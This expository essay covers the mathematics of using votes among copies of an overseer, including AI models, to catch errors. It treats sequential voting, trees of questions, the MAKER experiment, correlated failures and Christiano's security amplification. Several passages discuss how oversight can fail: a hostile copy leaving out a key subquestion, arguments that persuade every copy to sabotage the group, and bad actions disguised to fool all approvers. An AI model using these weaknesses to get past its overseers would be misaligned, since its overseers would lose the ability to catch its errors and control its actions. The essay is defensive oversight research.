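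Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than this one. So if there are two possible answers, and copies are independent and equally accurate, stopping at a given lead takes the fewest consultations on average of any voting rule with error rates at least as low. An overseer could still do better with another kind of evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

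Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how many observations Wald's test saves compared with a test that uses a fixed number. Their model assumes that evidence arrives continuously in small, weak pieces, which is a fair approximation for voters who are right only slightly more than half the time. If both kinds of error are equally acceptable, the test saves between 36% and 75% of observations on average. The saving is 58% for an error rate of 1% and grows very slowly as the target error rate falls, reaching 70% only at about two errors in ten million.

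Wald's test also allows different limits for the two kinds of error. This is useful for an overseer that approves actions, because approving a dangerous action is usually worse than rejecting a safe one. A group might require a lead of four votes to approve and only two to reject. At p = 99%, it would approve a dangerous action about once in 96 million cases and reject a safe one about once in 9,800. Safe actions would take about 4.1 consultations each and dangerous ones about 2. But Doerks and colleagues show that when both limits are very strict and very different, the saving over a fixed vote can shrink to almost nothing for whichever kind of case takes longer.

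### Why high reliability is cheap and low accuracy is expensive

Raising the required lead by one multiplies the odds of a right answer by p/(1−p), but adds only about 1/(2p−1) consultations. The cost therefore grows with the logarithm of the desired reliability. To bring the error rate down to a small value δ, the lead has to be about

k ≈ ln(1/δ) / ln(p/(1−p)).

Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million requires roughly doubling the vote lead, as does cutting it from one in a million to one in a trillion.

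Each tenfold cut in the error rate costs about the same number of extra consultations. That number depends heavily on p.

| Accuracy of one copy (p) | Factor by which one more vote of lead multiplies the odds | Extra consultations for a tenfold cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 28 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 115 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 2,880 |

(The figure of half a consultation is an average over many tenfold cuts, since a group can only raise the lead by whole votes.)

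With an overseer that is right 60% of the time, a majority of three lowers the error rate only from 40% to 35%. Reaching 1% takes a lead of 12 votes and about 59 consultations on average. A fixed majority vote would need 133, so the sequential rule uses 56% fewer consultations, close to the 58% reduction that Doerks and colleagues calculate for their model. The number of consultations varies a good deal, though, and about 5% of questions would need more than 133. Anyone with a firm deadline would need to set a limit and accept whichever answer is ahead at that point.

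An overseer that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 34 votes and about 170 consultations to reach an error rate of one in a million. The overseer that is right 99% of the time reaches that rate with a lead of three and 3.06 consultations, so the less accurate one takes about 56 times as many consultations.

Two things go wrong as p approaches one half. Each vote says less about which answer is right, so the required lead grows, and the lead also builds up more slowly because right and wrong votes nearly cancel out. For p close to one half, the average cost is about

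ln(1/δ) / (8(p − ½)²).

Halving the distance between an overseer's error rate and one half therefore quadruples the number of consultations the vote needs. Aksu's bound for a fixed majority vote follows the same pattern, with 2 in place of the 8. The fourfold difference between these constants matches the 75% saving that Doerks and colleagues find in the limit of very strict targets.

For a weak overseer, it may be better to improve each answer than to collect more. If a copy could raise its accuracy from 60% to 70% by thinking three times as long, a tenfold cut in errors would take the equivalent of about 20 of the original consultations instead of 28. At 99%, the same cut takes only about half a consultation, so slower, more careful answers would help much less. Many human overseers would probably fall in between, as Brun and colleagues cite accuracies of 70% to 95% for people doing small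 tasks online.

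## Voting throughout a tree of questions

Whoever runs a tree of consultations has to decide where to hold votes as well as how many to collect. If every question splits into ten subquestions, down to six levels below the top question, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 questions, each answered by a copy. Suppose again that ε is 1%, that errors are independent, that each question has one right and one wrong answer, and that a single bad answer anywhere spoils the result. Without voting, the tree contains about 11,000 bad answers on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 10^4850.

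### At the top or at every node

Running the whole tree three times and voting on the final answers takes 3.3 million consultations and achieves nothing, because each tree contains thousands of errors.

The same number of consultations is far more effective if three copies answer each question and pass the majority answer upward. This leaves about 330 bad answers, which is still far too many, but adding a few more votes at each node removes nearly all of them.

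| Where the copies vote | Consultations | Bad answers expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.1 million | 11,111 | practically 0 |
| Final answer only, three whole trees | 3.3 million | 11,111 in each tree | practically 0 |
| Every node, three votes | 3.3 million | 331 | practically 0 |
| Every node, five votes | 5.6 million | 11 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Every node, lead of three | 3.4 million | 1.1 | 32% |
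| Every node, lead of four | 4.5 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of four costs less than a full five votes and leaves about a thousandth as many bad answers.

Voting on whole branches falls between the two extremes. A question and its ten subquestions take 11 consultations, and at least one of them goes wrong 10.5% of the time. If three copies of each such branch vote on its result, about 3,100 of the tree's 101,000 branches give a bad result. Having three copies vote at every node takes the same number of consultations and leaves 331 bad answers. Requiring a lead of seven in the branch votes would reduce the expected number of bad branches to 0.03, but would take 9.8 million consultations, more than twice as many as a lead of four at every node. Branches of more than 68 consultations are wrong more often than right, so voting on them makes a bad result more likely.

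Votes on a single question can also lose information as they move up the tree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) compares two ways of collecting nine votes from agents that are each right 80% of the time. A plain majority of the nine is wrong 1.96% of the time. If the agents form three groups of three and each group reports only its majority, the error rate rises to 3.02%, because two groups that vote 2–1 for the wrong answer can outvote a third that is unanimous for the right one. If each group instead reports the number of votes for each answer, the error rate returns to 1.96%.

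### Shared or fresh subanswers

Three copies that vote on a question also need answers to its subquestions. One way to limit the number of consultations is to obtain each subanswer once, by a vote, and show it to all three copies. The tree above takes 3.3 million consultations under this arrangement.

The alternative is for each copy to commission its own subanswers. Each of the three copies at the top then asks ten subquestions, three copies answer each of those, and each of them asks ten more. The number of consultations grows thirtyfold at every level instead of tenfold, and the total is

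3 × (1 + 30 + 30² + … + 30⁶) ≈ 2.3 billion,

about 680 times as many.

When three copies share subanswers, one bad subanswer misleads all of them, and they may all agree on a wrong answer. Krishnamaneni models a similar case, in which nine agents share evidence that is bad 10% of the time, and each err 80% of the time when it is bad. The majority's error rate rises from 1.96% to 11.57%, and adding more agents could not bring it below 10%. Ten subanswers that nobody has voted on, each bad 1% of the time, would include a bad one about 10% of the time, which is about as often as the shared evidence is bad. Voting at the top of a tree therefore can't replace voting lower down.

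With fresh subtrees, a bad subanswer reaches only one of the three copies, and the other two can outvote it. Let e be the error rate of the voted answers one level down. A copy fails if it errs itself or receives at least one bad subanswer, which happens with probability

x = 1 − (1−ε)(1−e)^10,

and the vote among three such copies is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. At ε = 1%, the error rate starts at 0.03% at the bottom and reaches only 0.13% at the top of the tree. Three votes per node with shared subanswers almost never produce an error-free tree.

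Even so, sharing is usually the better choice. With shared subanswers and a lead of five, the tree takes 5.7 million consultations and fails about 0.01% of the time. The fresh subtrees fail roughly ten times as often and take 400 times as many consultations. With fresh subtrees and three votes, the error rate settles at a low level however deep the tree is, but only if ε is below about 0.85%. When ε is 1%, the error rate keeps rising with depth and reaches 19% in a tree with fourteen levels below the top.

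This comparison relies on the errors being independent. Fresh subtrees would be more valuable if copies that read the same material tended to make the same mistakes. A compromise is to use three separate trees only at the top and share subanswers within each, which triples the work instead of multiplying it by 680.

### When copies split a question differently

Sharing also works only if the copies need the same subanswers. When asked how to secure a network, one copy may divide the work by machine and another by type of attack. Their subquestions then don't match, so neither can use the other's subanswers.

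If one copy chooses the split for the whole group, voting on the answers won't fix a bad split. The tree has 111,111 questions that need splitting, so if copies choose badly 1% of the time, about 1,100 of the splits will be bad. A hostile copy could leave out the subquestion that matters.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried voting on the splits, in a small experiment on multiplying large numbers. Several agents each propose a way to break the problem into two simpler ones, together with a way to combine the results. Other agents vote on the proposals until one has k votes. The system solves both parts, breaking them down further if necessary, and then votes again on the combined answer. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those of two six-digit numbers, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini throughout.

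In the large tree, a vote of this kind would add perhaps eight consultations to each question that splits, with five copies proposing and at least three voting. This adds about 0.9 million consultations, or 20% more than a lead of four requires on its own. The increase is modest because nine in ten questions are at the bottom of the tree and never split. Ensuring the quality of the splits is harder, because many different splits can be acceptable. Copies therefore have to judge the proposals instead of counting matches, and they run into the same difficulties as Christiano's three copies.

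### How many extra consultations a question needs

Some questions don't need extra votes at every node. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied a simplified version of the problem in *Computing with Noisy Information*, where a program has to compute some function of N hidden bits. It can look up any bit as often as it likes, but each lookup independently gives the wrong value with a fixed probability below one half.

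Voting at every node of a tree uses a simple method that always works. If the program would make d lookups if there were no errors, it repeats each lookup a number of times proportional to log(d/Q), where Q is the acceptable failure probability, and takes the majority answer. Each majority is then wrong with probability at most Q/d, so the probability that any of them is wrong is at most Q. Handling errors therefore increases the number of lookups by at most a logarithmic factor.

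Feige and colleagues proved that some functions need this factor and others don't. The number of lookups grows as follows:

| Function of N bits | Lookups, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| OR (is any bit 1?) and AND (are all bits 1?) | N log(1/Q) |
| Threshold (are at least K bits 1?) | N log(m/Q), where m is the smaller of K and N−K |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | N log(N/Q) |

All of these take N lookups without errors. With errors, OR still needs a fixed number of lookups per bit, while parity needs more per bit as N grows.

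A sports tournament shows how OR avoids the extra factor. Suppose the better team wins each game with some fixed probability above one half, and the organisers want the best of N teams to win. They could have each pair play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Each round has half as many pairings as the one before, so the total stays at about 3N games even though the later series are long. The best team's risk of elimination is highest in the first round and shrinks quickly after that. Computing OR means finding the largest bit, so a program can likewise check every input briefly, then check the few promising candidates thoroughly.

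Parity allows no such shortcut. One wrong bit changes the answer, and nothing about the other bits reveals which one is wrong.

Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, worked out the constant for threshold functions. For K up to about half of N and a small tolerated failure probability δ, the program needs approximately

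N ln(K/δ) / ((1−2ε) ln((1−ε)/ε))

lookups. With a million bits, ε = 1% and δ = 1%, that is about 1.02 lookups per bit to find out whether any bit is 1, and 3.9 per bit to find out whether at least half of them are. The second figure is very close to the 4.08 consultations per node that a lead of four takes.

Most functions behave more like parity than like OR. Evans and Pippenger (1996), in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*, showed that almost all functions of N bits need on the order of N log N lookups, even on an average input. The more recent results identify these functions by their total influence. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the function's value when all the bits are random, and the total influence I is the sum over all bits. It is N for parity and nearly zero for OR, because a bit in OR matters only if all the others are 0.

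Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that any function whose total influence is proportional to N needs on the order of N log N lookups. They also showed that checking whether a network of n computers is connected takes on the order of n² log n lookups, if each lookup checks whether two computers have a direct link. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) extends the first result by proving that any function with total influence I needs at least on the order of I log I lookups. Some functions need more. A majority vote needs on the order of N log N lookups, although its total influence grows only with the square root of N. A stronger theorem in the same paper covers that case.

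For a tree of overseers, these lower bounds mean that clever scheduling cannot always replace votes. If the final answer depends on its subanswers in the way parity does, the number of consultations per subanswer has to grow with the logarithm of the number of subanswers, even if a perfect coordinator chooses each consultation based on all the earlier ones. For a million subanswers and an ε of 1%, this is manageable because the factor is only about four.

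To find out whether any line in a set of log files records a break-in, the overseer can read most lines once and recheck only the suspicious ones. The saving depends on a reliable coordinator, since only the lookups are noisy in Feige and colleagues' model. Ordinary software can reliably combine a million yes-or-no answers, but not a million pieces of advice about economic policy.

The tournament also suggests taking more votes near the top of a tree, where there are few questions and an error is most likely to matter. The top four levels of the example contain only 1,111 questions. Raising the required lead for these questions from four votes to ten would add about 6,800 consultations, or 0.15% of the total.

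Another approach is to check answers against each other instead of asking each question again. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses networks in which each check covers several answers, such as a test of whether a group of proof steps fits together. A passed check confirms every step in the group. A failed check identifies the bad step only if all the others are already known to be right. One check for every ten sibling answers would add only about 10% to the computation needed for the tree. But the theory assumes that agents and checks may fail to respond but never confidently give a wrong verdict, so it doesn't cover the errors that voting is meant to correct.

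### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at this scale in November 2025. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without error. The task is a chain rather than a tree, because each move starts from the position after the previous move, but one uncorrected error would still have spoiled the result.

MAKER gives each move to fresh calls of gpt-4.1-mini. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks, and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was not of that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The call replies with a move and the resulting position, and this pair is its vote. Voting continues until one pair leads every other by three votes, so each move takes at least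 three calls.

MAKER also discards a reply and asks again if the reply is longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or contains a formatting mistake, such as a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Both of these "red flags" tend to accompany confused reasoning. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one of the long replies, the model overlooked the smallest disk on top of the disk it was trying to move, then reasoned in circles until it reached the length limit.

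The system needed only a small lead because the required lead grows so slowly with the length of the task. If each call is right with probability p, the whole task of s steps succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a 95% chance of completing 20 disks, a lead of three votes is enough if fewer than about 0.37% of the replies are wrong. An error rate of 1% would require a lead of four, and 10% would require a lead of eight. The required lead grows with ln s, so the total number of replies grows with s ln s, the same logarithmic factor as for parity. At one error per thousand replies, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

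This law also lets one estimate the cost before starting. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on samples of the steps. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest estimated total cost of the commercial models. Error rates barely changed as they added disks, because each call still made only one move.

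Voting on longer stretches would have required far more computation. If each call makes m moves and votes count only when whole sequences match, the computation is multiplied by a factor that includes 1/p^(m−1), because long sequences seldom match exactly. At p = 99%, 1/p^(m−1) is 1.1 for ten moves, 2.7 for a hundred, and about 23,000 for a thousand.

### How independent the errors were

The calculation assumes that calls don't repeat each other's mistakes. Before introducing the red flags, Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong in both runs.

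This is encouraging but not very precise. At about one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if a second call repeated the first one's mistake a fifth of the time, there would be about an 11% chance of finding no repeats among ten errors.

The full run provided a larger sample. If errors were independent and steps equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long replies, especially if they also repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. Red flags removed some of these coincidences but had little effect on the average error rate, so their main benefit was to make errors less likely to coincide.

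Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read one peg upside down, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for this mistake between two answers. If the vote had counted only moves, those votes would have been added together. In extra samples taken after the decision, the right answer's lead grew.

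A short program could have rejected the wrong move, because putting disk 13 on disk 2 breaks the rules. MAKER omitted this check to test how much of the task could be solved using only the model's own answers.

### What made the task suitable

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether a model can carry out a plan. Each step also had only one right move, so the system could count votes by matching identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that devising a plan is more open-ended, and that even one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. They suggest rewording the question between votes so that separate calls to the model are less likely to make the same mistake.

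MAKER also benefited from giving each call everything it needed. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show that if each handoff between calls loses something important with probability h, a task of a million steps succeeds with probability at most about e^(−1,000,000h), no matter how good the votes are. Both h and the error rate of the votes have to be around one in a million or lower. MAKER passes on the complete position of the disks, so h is close to zero. An overseer who passes on a written summary of a security review would probably lose something important more often.

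Handoffs can also make it worse to split work into smaller steps. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent makes more mistakes as its material accumulates, and splitting the work helps only if it avoids more errors than the handoffs cause. With their illustrative figures for checking a ledger, the best arrangement without voting gives each agent four or five transactions. When they ran a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, agents that each handled five transactions did better than a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

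*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) most directly challenges MAKER's approach, using a puzzle with far fewer steps. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 cells, which takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. Pushkin and Abbé gave the model o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one led by three votes. This solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12, and none at n = 13.

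With the stronger model GPT-5.2, the same voting rule succeeded in every run at n = 14, in none at n = 15, and in 96% at n = 16, so length did not cause the failures. Most moves were almost always right, but a few hard ones were wrong more than half the time. On those moves, the voters usually settle on the wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead makes this more likely. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread much more evenly, and its error rate was at most 8% on any step for up to 12 disks.

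The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé left out the red flags. The main error they found was dropping or adding a checker in a long row of one colour, which makes the board the wrong length. A format check like MAKER's, which counts the disks, would probably have caught many of these errors. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red flags would help when a model is confidently wrong, which seems right for mistakes that leave the board looking normal.

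Their own remedy is to ask for a hard move in a different way when the first votes on it disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and these predictions count as votes on the move in question. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move at n = 15 right only 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 rose from zero to 76%, but it used nearly five times as many tokens.

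## Errors that all copies share

In Checkers Jumping, requiring a larger vote lead could not correct the few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time, even though the model nearly always got the other moves right. The calculations for trees of questions assumed that a copy is equally likely to fail on every question. When failure rates vary between questions, the average failure rate no longer determines how much voting helps.

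### Failure rates that differ by question

Let ε(x) be the failure rate on question x, the probability that a randomly drawn copy answers it badly. A majority vote of three copies on x is wrong with probability 3ε(x)² − 2ε(x)³, and the overall error rate is the average of this probability over all questions. The table compares five ways of spreading failures across questions, each with an average failure rate of 1%. Questions not listed in a row have a failure rate of zero.

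| How the failures are spread | One copy | Three copies | Eleven copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 1% of the time | 1% | 0.03% | less than 1 in a billion | 0 |
| 5% of questions fail 20% of the time | 1% | 0.52% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 2% of questions fail half the time | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% of questions always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% of questions fail 80% of the time | 1% | 1.12% | 1.24% | 1.25% |

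If each copy fails on a question half the time, the majority vote also fails half the time. Every copy gives the bad answer when the failure rate is 100%. In the last row, voting does harm by making a likely failure nearly certain.

Condorcet's 50% threshold applies to each question separately, and the gains and losses from voting are symmetric around it. Taking the majority of three votes lowers the error rate by 9.6 percentage points on a question the overseer gets wrong 20% of the time, and raises it by the same amount on one it gets wrong 80% of the time. If an overseer faced equal numbers of both, voting would not change its overall error rate.

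With unlimited votes, the majority is wrong only on questions that each copy is more likely to get wrong than right. Aksu proves this for anything the copies share, such as a question, a document or their training. Leaving aside exact ties, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that these shared circumstances push each copy's accuracy below one half. If they lower accuracy but keep it above one half, voting still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

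The error floor is the error rate that remains no matter how many votes are added. It can't be more than twice the average failure rate, because every question on which most copies fail contributes at least half a failure to the average. Unlimited voting could therefore raise the error rate of an overseer with ε = 1% to nearly 2%.

Putting each question to two copies gives some warning of shared errors. When one copy fails, the probability that a second copy fails on the same question is 1%, 20%, 50%, 100% and 80% in the five rows of the table. The floor is at most four times the share of questions on which both copies fail, because two copies both fail more than a quarter of the time on any question where ε(x) is above one half.

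### A few failures in common

Even a few shared errors, mistakes that several copies make on the same question for the same reason, can account for most of the errors that remain after voting. Suppose that each copy fails on 1% of questions, and that 1% of those failures are shared by every copy while the rest are independent. All the copies then fail together on 1 question in 10,000, and voting cannot reduce the error rate below that. In a tree of a million questions, about 100 wrong answers would remain however many copies vote.

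| Votes per question | Bad answers per million, all failures independent | Bad answers per million, 1 failure in 100 shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 392 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 110 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 100 |

Shared failures make only a modest difference with three votes, but with seven they account for almost all of the errors, so adding more votes barely helps.

For a 99% chance that the tree contains no bad answer, no more than about one failure in a million could be shared. Two copies per question would be too few to test for this, because at ε = 1% independent copies fail together by chance on one question in 10,000, which would hide the shared failures. With five copies, such coincidences almost disappear, but a tester would still have to put about 300 million questions to all five, and find none on which all five fail, to be 95% confident that the share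 was that low.

The same arithmetic applies to MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. If about one reply in a thousand is wrong, MAKER has at least a 95% chance of finishing only if no more than roughly one error in 20,000 is common to all the calls. Its single error-free run is weak evidence that the true share was so low, because such a run would still have succeeded about a third of the time if one error in a thousand had been common to all the calls.

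Stricter voting rules can't push the error rate below the rate of shared mistakes. Suppose a group carries out an action only if all five copies approve it, and each copy wrongly approves a dangerous action 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 billion cases. If all five copies share one in a hundred of their mistakes, it gets through once in 10,000.

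### The one-factor model

Few failures are entirely shared or entirely private. A badly worded question might make every copy somewhat more likely to fail without making any of them certain to fail. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) describe this with a model that credit risk analysts use for loans that default together.

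In this model, each copy has a hidden score on each question:

√ρ W + √(1−ρ) e.

Each copy's score has two parts. The first, W, is the same for all copies and represents how misleading the question is. The second, e, is drawn separately for each copy. Both come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score the copies share. A copy answers correctly if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), so each copy is right with probability p on average. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

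In a very large vote, the private parts cancel out and only W matters. If W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority goes wrong. For p above one half, the error floor is the probability of such a draw:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

To calculate the floor on the error rate, one converts a copy's accuracy into standard deviations, divides by the square root of ρ, and looks up how often a standard normal draw falls at least that far below zero. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.58, roughly what Li and Hai measured between language models from different families, dividing by √ρ gives 1.105, and the floor is about 13.5%. Unlimited voting removes only about a third of the original 20% error rate.

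| Accuracy of one copy | Floor at ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.24 | ρ = 0.58 | ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.39% | 4.3% | 13.5% | 18% |
| 99% | 1 in 11 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.11% | 0.58% |

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that in this model no rule for combining the votes can get below this floor, as long as both answers are equally likely beforehand and the copies err equally often on each. Lowering the floor requires voters who are more accurate or whose errors overlap less.

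Li and Hai also show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. They consider nine agents that each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If the agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, approval by all nine can be less reassuring than approval by eight, since a single dissent makes it less likely that something misled the whole group. An overseer that approves actions could well face this problem, because anyone who disguises a bad action as a good one is trying to fool every copy in the same way.

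The model fits small groups fairly well. Li and Hai estimated its parameters from the votes of 28 language models on half of the questions in four yes-or-no tasks, then predicted the loss from mistakes by groups of three to nine voters on the other half. The one-factor model accounted for 91% of the variation in these losses, compared with 84% for a model that assumed independence and 97% for one that gave each pair of voters its own correlation. The floor is an extrapolation from groups of this size to unlimited ones, so it is less certain than the predictions.

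### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise shared errors is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Aksu derives it from the scatter in the share of right votes. For n independent votes, the variance of this share is p(1−p)/n. If any two votes have correlation γ, counting a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)γ. The n votes therefore scatter as much as

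n / (1 + (n−1)γ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, three votes are worth 2.5 independent votes, ten are worth 5.3, and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of votes is worth more than ten.

In the one-factor model, ρ describes the hidden scores and is different from the correlation γ. Many authors write ρ for both, so it is easy to put the wrong one into the formula. For copies that are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a γ of about 0.35, and any number of copies is equivalent to at most 2.8 independent votes.

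This figure is useful for judging how precisely a group's vote share reflects the copies' average accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. If each copy errs half the time on 2% of questions and never on the rest, a vote among unlimited copies is equivalent to about two independent votes and does not reduce the error rate. If each copy instead errs 20% of the time on 5% of questions, the vote is equivalent to only about five independent votes but removes all errors.

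The figure is most misleading when errors are rare. If ε is 1% and one failure in a hundred is shared, γ is only about 0.01, so the figure for a very large vote is about 101 independent copies. A majority of 101 independent copies that are each right 99% of the time would practically never be wrong, but the shared failures keep the actual error rate from falling below 1 in 10,000.

### Very rare errors

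The one-factor model may also underestimate how often copies share rare errors. For a fixed ρ, a second copy repeats a smaller share of the first copy's failures as failures become rarer, because extreme draws of W are so rare in a normal distribution. At ρ = 0.58, the second copy repeats 17% of the first copy's failures when ε is 1%, but only 1.1% when ε is one in a million.

Compare this with the simpler model, in which some failures strike every copy and the rest are independent. One can choose the number of shared failures so that two copies fail together exactly as often as in the one-factor model. The two models then give these floors:

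| Failure rate of one copy | Failures that a second copy repeats | Floor, one-factor model | Floor, some failures common to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1% | 1 in 4.6 billion | 1 in 90 million |

The choice of model makes little difference at ε = 1%, but at one in a million the floors differ by a factor of about 50. A test with two copies per question could not distinguish the models. Doing so would require three or more copies per question, on questions that almost never cause a failure.

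The evidence for the one-factor model and its relatives comes from errors much more common than one in a million. Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version with a separate correlation for each pair of models to 12 language models answering medical questions. It closely reproduced how often several models were wrong at once, including on the rare questions that nearly all of them got wrong. But the models in their three experiments had error rates between about 4% and 34%, and the paper leaves other kinds of dependence to future work. These results don't show that one-in-a-million failures would also be mostly private. Some of the rarest failures might well be the most widely shared, for instance if they come from an argument that works on everyone who hears it but that nobody would meet by accident.

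### Arguments that sway every copy

Christiano uses this case to distinguish reliability amplification from security amplification. The person with a one-in-a-million urge to watch the world burn has a random lapse, so the other copies can outvote them. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group would persuade every copy that sees it. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is the task of building a group that is harder to attack than its members.

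Reliability amplification deals with questions where the failure probability ε(x) is low, and security amplification with those where it is high. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because the share of bad inputs is a poor measure of the danger when somebody is looking for one. If only one message in 10³⁰ can corrupt an overseer, the overseer is very unlikely to receive one by chance, but a skilled opponent might still find one. If finding an attack is exponentially difficult, though, nobody will find one in practice.

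In meta-execution, the method Christiano proposed, a group of copies answers a question together. Each copy sees only a small piece of the question, and the copies decide among themselves how to put the pieces together. Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a message contains the phrase, a separate copy could receive each word and answer questions about it. Another copy could work with a description such as "the assertion that x does not have property y", and look up x and y only as needed. The group could then understand the message without any copy reading the phrase.

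The agent doesn't know which phrase is dangerous, so it can't deliberately avoid it and might write it by accident in a message to another copy. Christiano therefore wants the copies to act partly at random, for instance in how they word their messages. An attacker who can't predict the wording can't reliably make the phrase appear. The randomness turns a consistent failure into an occasional one, which reliability amplification can reduce.

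The first step doesn't have to be perfect for the gain to be large. Suppose a message makes every copy fail, and that splitting and rewording it reduces the failure rate to 5%, independently for each copy. Three votes then bring the rate down to 0.7%, and voting until one answer leads by three brings it to about 1 in 7,000. If the rewording reduces the failure rate only to 60%, three votes raise it to 65%. Voting helps only if the rewording brings the failure rate ε(x) below one half.

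Pushkin and Abbé's remedy for the hard moves in Checkers Jumping works similarly. Starting from an earlier position puts the same question in a different form, which can avoid the mistake.

### How small a safe piece has to be

Splitting an input helps only if the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano tried to make this precise by defining a question's complexity as the negative logarithm of the probability that a person choosing questions at random would come up with it. In base 2, a question that turns up once in a hundred million draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. If every question can be split until the pieces are simpler than the simplest attack, no individual copy sees an attack. The group could still fail even if every member behaved well.

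A subquestion must discard some information to be simpler than the question it came from. For example, asking when an event happened could help establish whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquestion that could have come from many larger questions is more likely to turn up at random than any one of them, so it counts as simpler. Christiano estimated that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion must drop about five bits of information about the original. He doubted that this was the right definition of complexity.

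Christiano thought it would be easy to test whether a hundred million random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. One person who invents a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. A little deliberate searching should find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random choice. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where attacks would begin to appear within that range, which spans more than 70 bits.

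Arguments are probably the hardest inputs to split, because at some point a copy has to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Christiano suggests having copies review a record of how others reached their verdict and ask whether those steps should have convinced anyone. An attacker might construct an argument that is persuasive at every such level, and then no amount of security amplification would make it harder to find. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example of a wrong argument with this property, and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

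Splitting the work also makes a group less capable. If no translator sees a whole sentence, the group will translate badly. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, applies the translation example to corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Christiano's plan depends on people having a notion of corrigibility that is preserved under amplification. If that notion is as hard to break into parts as a translator's feel for French, copies that each see only a few words could lose it without noticing.

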